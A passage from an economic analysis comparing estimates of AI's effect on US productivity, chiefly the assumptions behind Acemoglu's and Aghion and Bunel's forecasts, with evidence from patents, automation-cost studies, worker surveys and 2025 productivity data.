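According to the same account, Aghion said that AI may outdo the computing revolution. Whether a gain of 1.08 points would do so depends on the measure. Converted to labour productivity, it is 1.6 to 1.9 points, about twice the 0.8 points given for computing in his note with Bunel. But as a rise in TFP growth, 1.08 points is less than the 1.3 points he reported in 2025 for computing.

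US TFP grew by only 0.4% a year between 2006 and 2019, according to figures in Aghion's 2025 article. If all of that growth came from research, adding another 0.4 points a year would require roughly doubling the useful output of research. If underlying growth were 1% a year, research output would have to rise by about 40%. If the extra growth were permanent, it would eventually add more to productivity than the 0.68 points a year, which end when adoption does. After 17 years, 0.4 points a year would add up to as much as the whole 6.8%.

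### From discoveries to output

Doubling research output is hard because research has many steps. If AI did half of them instantly and the other half took as long as before, a project would finish only twice as fast. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Drug development, for instance, still needs clinical trials. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that Aghion's earlier work with Benjamin and Charles Jones includes the same limit, even for AI that could replace people in research.

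Acemoglu left science out of his 2024 estimate because he thought large effects unlikely within ten years. AI has since begun to produce important new results, especially in mathematics, so it would be a mistake to infer from his omission that AI will contribute little to science itself. These results don't settle his claim about productivity, because a proof raises output only when somebody uses it to make a product better or cheaper, and that can take decades.

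Patents are a step closer to output, and the evidence from them is encouraging. Bergeaud counts a US patent as using AI if it cites at least one academic paper on AI. The share of such patents rose from almost nothing before 2010 to about 5% in 2022, and they receive nearly twice as many later citations as other patents in the same technical class and month. But about three-quarters of them are in computing. Bergeaud also warns that inventors may choose AI for their more ambitious projects, in which case AI did not cause the additional citations.

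Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) find that firms that install AI products go on to patent more than firms that do not, and that their new patents attract more citations. Adopters also spend more on research and development, so some of the extra patents may come from a larger budget.

More patents have not brought faster growth in the past, though. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that US firms have been getting more patents from each unit of research input. The link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has held fairly steady, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. This partly supports Aghion's case, since it suggests that extra inventions would still help. But it also means that inventions can increase for decades while overall growth is disappointing.

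Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, do find an effect in the national statistics. They estimate that software products and software research contributed half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, or about 1 point of the 2% a year, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–2017. The 0.6 points this adds to the acceleration is not far below Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 for computing. But software includes much besides AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure the gain from generative AI.

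### What concentrated markets could take away

Aghion doubts his own optimism mainly because of concerns about competition. In his account of the computing wave, firms such as Amazon, Google and Walmart were better organised than their rivals and used the new technology to expand, which raised productivity at first. But they grew so dominant, partly by buying other companies, that new firms saw little point in challenging them. Fewer firms entered from about 2000, and innovation slowed. Aghion blames competition policy for letting this happen.

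The figures in *Job maker or job taker?* fit this explanation. US TFP grew by 2.1% a year in 1996–2005 but by only 0.4% a year in 2006–2019, half its rate before the wave. Growth over the whole 24 years averaged about 1.1% a year, only 0.3 percentage points above the earlier rate. A forecast modelled on 1996–2005 leaves out the slowdown that followed. But the timing alone doesn't prove that dominant firms caused the slowdown. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge other explanations, including errors in measuring productivity and the possibility that digital inventions mainly improved entertainment.

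With AI, they argue, the problem could come sooner because large companies dominate from the start. Aghion points to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing and to a single big supplier of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Cœuré worried that the same companies could make AI expensive to adopt, which would lower the profitable share in the formula. Aghion worries mostly about new firms and their inventions, so the problem he describes threatens the extra 0.4 points at least as much as the 0.68.

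Adoption may add to the concentration. In French data from 2018 to 2020, Aghion and colleagues find that the firms using AI were mostly much larger and more productive than the rest. They want governments to give smaller firms better access to data and computing power. Aghion also favours open-source AI, which new companies can build on without an established company's permission. He does not estimate how much weak competition would reduce growth.

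## Which assumptions make the difference, and what the evidence says

Aghion and Bunel's formula gives about ten times Acemoglu's result mainly because they expect AI to reach far more of the economy. The MIT Stone Center lists the published inputs side by side, with the ratio between each pair. The last two columns here add how much each input contributes to the gap and what Acemoglu's 0.66% would become if he changed only that input.

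| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 10.3 | 100% | 6.8% |

Taking logarithms turns the product of the ratios into a sum, so each ratio's part of the gap can be measured as a share of the total. The natural logarithm of the exposed share's ratio, 3.0, is 1.10, and that of the overall ratio, 10.3, is 2.33, so the exposed share accounts for 1.10/2.33, or 47%, of the gap.

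Replacing any one of Acemoglu's assumptions with Aghion and Bunel's leaves his estimate of the ten-year productivity gain at 2% or less. Replacing both the share of work exposed to AI and the share of that work that is profitable to automate raises it to 4.3%, because the part of GDP that AI affects then rises from 4.6% to 30%. These two shares account for 80% of the gap between the estimates. How much AI helps on a given task, which is what most experiments measure, accounts for only 17%.

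### What the 60% counts

The 60% that Aghion and Bunel use is a share of workers, but they treat it as a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, used an index that links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities closely related to those applications. They split occupations at the median score and called the upper half highly exposed. In the United States, 68% of women and 51% of men work in that upper half, or about 60% of all workers. The IMF (2024) also reports that about 60% of workers in advanced economies are in high-exposure occupations.

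The 60% figure means that Americans tend to work in the more exposed occupations, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can do. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so half of all occupations would qualify however much or little AI could do. Pizzinelli and colleagues themselves warn that the index only ranks occupations and shouldn't be read as an absolute measure of exposure.

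It is hard to tell whether 60% is too high or too low. It counts all of a lawyer's working hours, including time in court, which overstates the share of tasks exposed to AI. But measuring a share of GDP requires weighting workers by pay, which would raise the figure because better-paid workers tend to be in more exposed occupations.

Acemoglu's 20% also has a problem. Arnon started from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and got 40% in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The ratings sort tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do: none, under 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. Acemoglu used scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, but these are only labels that Eloundou and colleagues added to make comparisons easier.

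According to Arnon, Acemoglu mistook the scores for percentages. He read 0.5 as "AI can do 50% of this task" and excluded that category, although AI could do up to 90% of each task in it. His exposed share therefore covers only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, a much stricter test than the 50% cut-off he meant to apply. Arnon restores the middle category with a weight of 70%. Using the evenly spaced scores as weights instead gives an exposed share of 38%, and adding the tasks under 50% to Arnon's version gives 48%.

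A figure near 40% is therefore better supported than 20% or 60%. With 40% in both calculations, Acemoglu's ten-year gain is 1.3% and Aghion and Bunel's is 4.6%. Their gain is then about three and a half times his, down from about ten times.

### A camera for the bakery

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, explain the profitable share with the example of a small bakery. Five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained vision system could do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year. In the paper's standard case, the engineering alone costs $1.765 million at the start and $242,840 a year after that.

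"Beyond AI Exposure" compares the cost of automating 414 visual tasks across US businesses with the cost of paying workers to do them. It uses a survey of people who knew each job to determine how accurate a system would have to be, then estimates the cost of building such a system and running it for five years. The system would be cheaper than the workers for work that accounts for 23% of the pay going to these tasks. Most firms are too small to recover the cost of a system, and even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

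Acemoglu treats 23% as the share that will be profitable within ten years, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* does too. But Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at "today's costs", so Aghion and Bunel read it correctly. Holding it at 23% for ten years assumes AI systems won't get cheaper to build.

Aghion and Bunel's own 50% has a weaker basis than it seems, though. Svanberg and colleagues simulated yearly cost falls of 10%, 20% and 50%. At 50% a year, half of the visual work becomes worth automating by 2026, while at 10% a year, less than half is worth automating even in 2042. Aghion and Bunel's 22% a year is close to the middle scenario, but it covers only the price of computing. The simulations reduce the cost of the whole system, including engineers and data, which matter much more than computing. Cutting the price of cloud computing by about 70% had little effect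 on the 23%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%.

Computing costs have fallen much faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At the 22% a year Aghion and Bunel assumed, a 12-fold fall would take ten years. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's includes better models as well as cheaper chips. Also, once computing is nearly free, further price falls save a firm little. Svanberg and colleagues expected the slowest-falling cost to set the pace of automation, and the cost of engineers is not falling nearly as fast as the cost of computing.

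The better argument for a high profitable share is that many firms can now use the same system. Svanberg and colleagues find that 88% of the visual work would be worth automating if one vision system could do each task for the entire US economy. They doubted that this would happen soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, and because signing up thousands of separate firms is expensive. Language models come closer, because the developer pays for training once and sells the same model to many customers. The bakery can use a chatbot for its letters without hiring an engineer. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language systems carry over between settings better than vision systems, though they expect that many firms will need to adapt them somewhat to their own products and records.

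So 50% may well be right for office work, but not for the reason Aghion and Bunel give. The 23% figure is also for systems that replace the worker on a task, while the experiments behind the labour cost saving mostly tested systems that help a worker. A system that helps a worker can be worth buying even if it is much less accurate, which is another reason to expect a share above 23%.

### Time saved on each task

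Aghion and Bunel's average gain of 40% is higher than Acemoglu's 27% because it includes programming and a later customer service result. Both averages mix two measures. The writing and programming results are reductions in time per task, but the customer service results are increases in output per hour. Converted to time saved, the customer service gains of 14% and 25% become 12% and 20%. This lowers Acemoglu's average only to 26% and Aghion and Bunel's only to 39%.

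The choice of programming study matters more. Arnon lists a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues of software development with the same tool, GitHub Copilot, in which developers completed 26% more tasks. That is a time saving of about 21%, against 55.8% in Peng and colleagues' experiment. If Aghion and Bunel used it instead, their average would be

(40% + 20% + 21%)/3 = 27%,

which is Acemoglu's number. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that puts average productivity gains in real workplaces at 15 to 30%. Converted to time savings, that is 13 to 23%, a little below even Acemoglu's figure.

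On this term, the evidence favours Acemoglu, at least when AI acts as an assistant. It's less clear what to assume when AI does the whole task. In another study on Arnon's list, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent that conducts job interviews, and found that job starts rose by 17% and retention by 18%. A measure of time saved per interviewer would miss both improvements. The labour saving on the interview itself could also be far above 40% where the agent needs little supervision.

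### What other economists get

Other economists have used similar formulas with their own inputs. Korinek and colleagues state the gain per task as a logarithm, and the table converts it to a cost saving. The yearly figures for their scenarios come from the MIT Stone Center.

| Estimate | Share of work AI affects | Saving on that work | Total TFP gain | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 |
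| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% in six years | 0.12 |
| Arnon | just under 10%, rising later | 25%, rising later | 1.5% by 2035 | about 0.15 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% in six years | 0.51 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% in six years | 2.10 |

The OECD range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, from Filippucci and colleagues, falls in the upper middle of this table. Arnon's result is low given that he doubles Acemoglu's exposed share, because he keeps the 23% at first and assumes firms take decades to adopt AI fully. Much of his gain therefore comes after 2035, and it reaches 3.7% only in 2075.

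Aghion and Bunel's baseline assumes AI will affect the same share of work as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but over about four more years. That makes the baseline look less like a middle estimate. But Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, so calling one "extreme" does not imply that it is unlikely.

They also estimate the share of work done with AI in mid-2026. From data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, they put the affected tasks at 14% of work. From government surveys of firms, they judge that people use AI about 10% of the times they do such a task. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. That share would have to roughly triple to reach Acemoglu's 4.6% by 2034, and grow more than twentyfold to reach Aghion and Bunel's 30%.

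Surveys of workers give a higher starting point. The Economist reports that the share of US work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If those hours are the right measure, AI passed Acemoglu's ten-year figure within about a year of his forecast. But an hour that involves AI may include only a few minutes of use, and some of that use saves nothing. The two measures differ by a factor of four, which makes it hard to judge the forecasts by adoption so far.

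Better information about AI's abilities may not resolve the disagreement either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, they expected GDP to grow by around 4% a year, compared with 15% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

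### Productivity since 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the customer service experiment, thinks the gains have begun to appear. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He relied on a revision that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer people than expected had produced the year's output.

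When he made that estimate, forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7%. The official figure, published days later, was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist then put productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. Both estimates preceded the official productivity figure for the year, but The Economist's has the advantage of including the fourth quarter.

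Even a real acceleration in productivity could have other causes. The Economist cites Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to output before anyone uses it to do their job better. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once they excluded the effect of such investment. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), the bank's president, called AI's effect on productivity growth uncertain. Tighter immigration policy also removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and this raised the average without anyone needing to become more productive.

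The Economist's own estimate of AI's contribution is 0.25 to 0.5 points over the past year. The arithmetic appears to be the 1.6-point rise in the share of hours involving AI, multiplied by a gain of 15 to 30%:

1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24 and 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48.

In the same unit, labour productivity growth, Acemoglu's forecast averages 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's averages 1.0 to 1.2. The estimate is therefore at least twice Acemoglu's forecast and at most half of Aghion and Bunel's. The Economist thinks the estimate is almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. The magazine also reports a study by Yotzov and colleagues in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

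A few more years of national data will not easily decide between the forecasts. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point in a given year, for reasons unrelated to AI. The typical error of an average over several years is then one point divided by the square root of the number of years. It would therefore take four years of data for a gain of one point a year to be twice the typical error, and 400 years for a gain of 0.1 points.

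Four years is also optimistic for Aghion and Bunel, because it rests on two unlikely assumptions, that the gain arrives evenly and that growth without AI would have stayed the same. Arnon expects AI to add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.18 points in 2030. Brynjolfsson argues that firms must spend heavily on new technology before the benefits show, which can hold down measured productivity for years. US labour productivity growth rose by about a point during the computing wave and fell by about a point afterwards, before generative AI existed, so another shift of that size could easily have nothing to do with AI.
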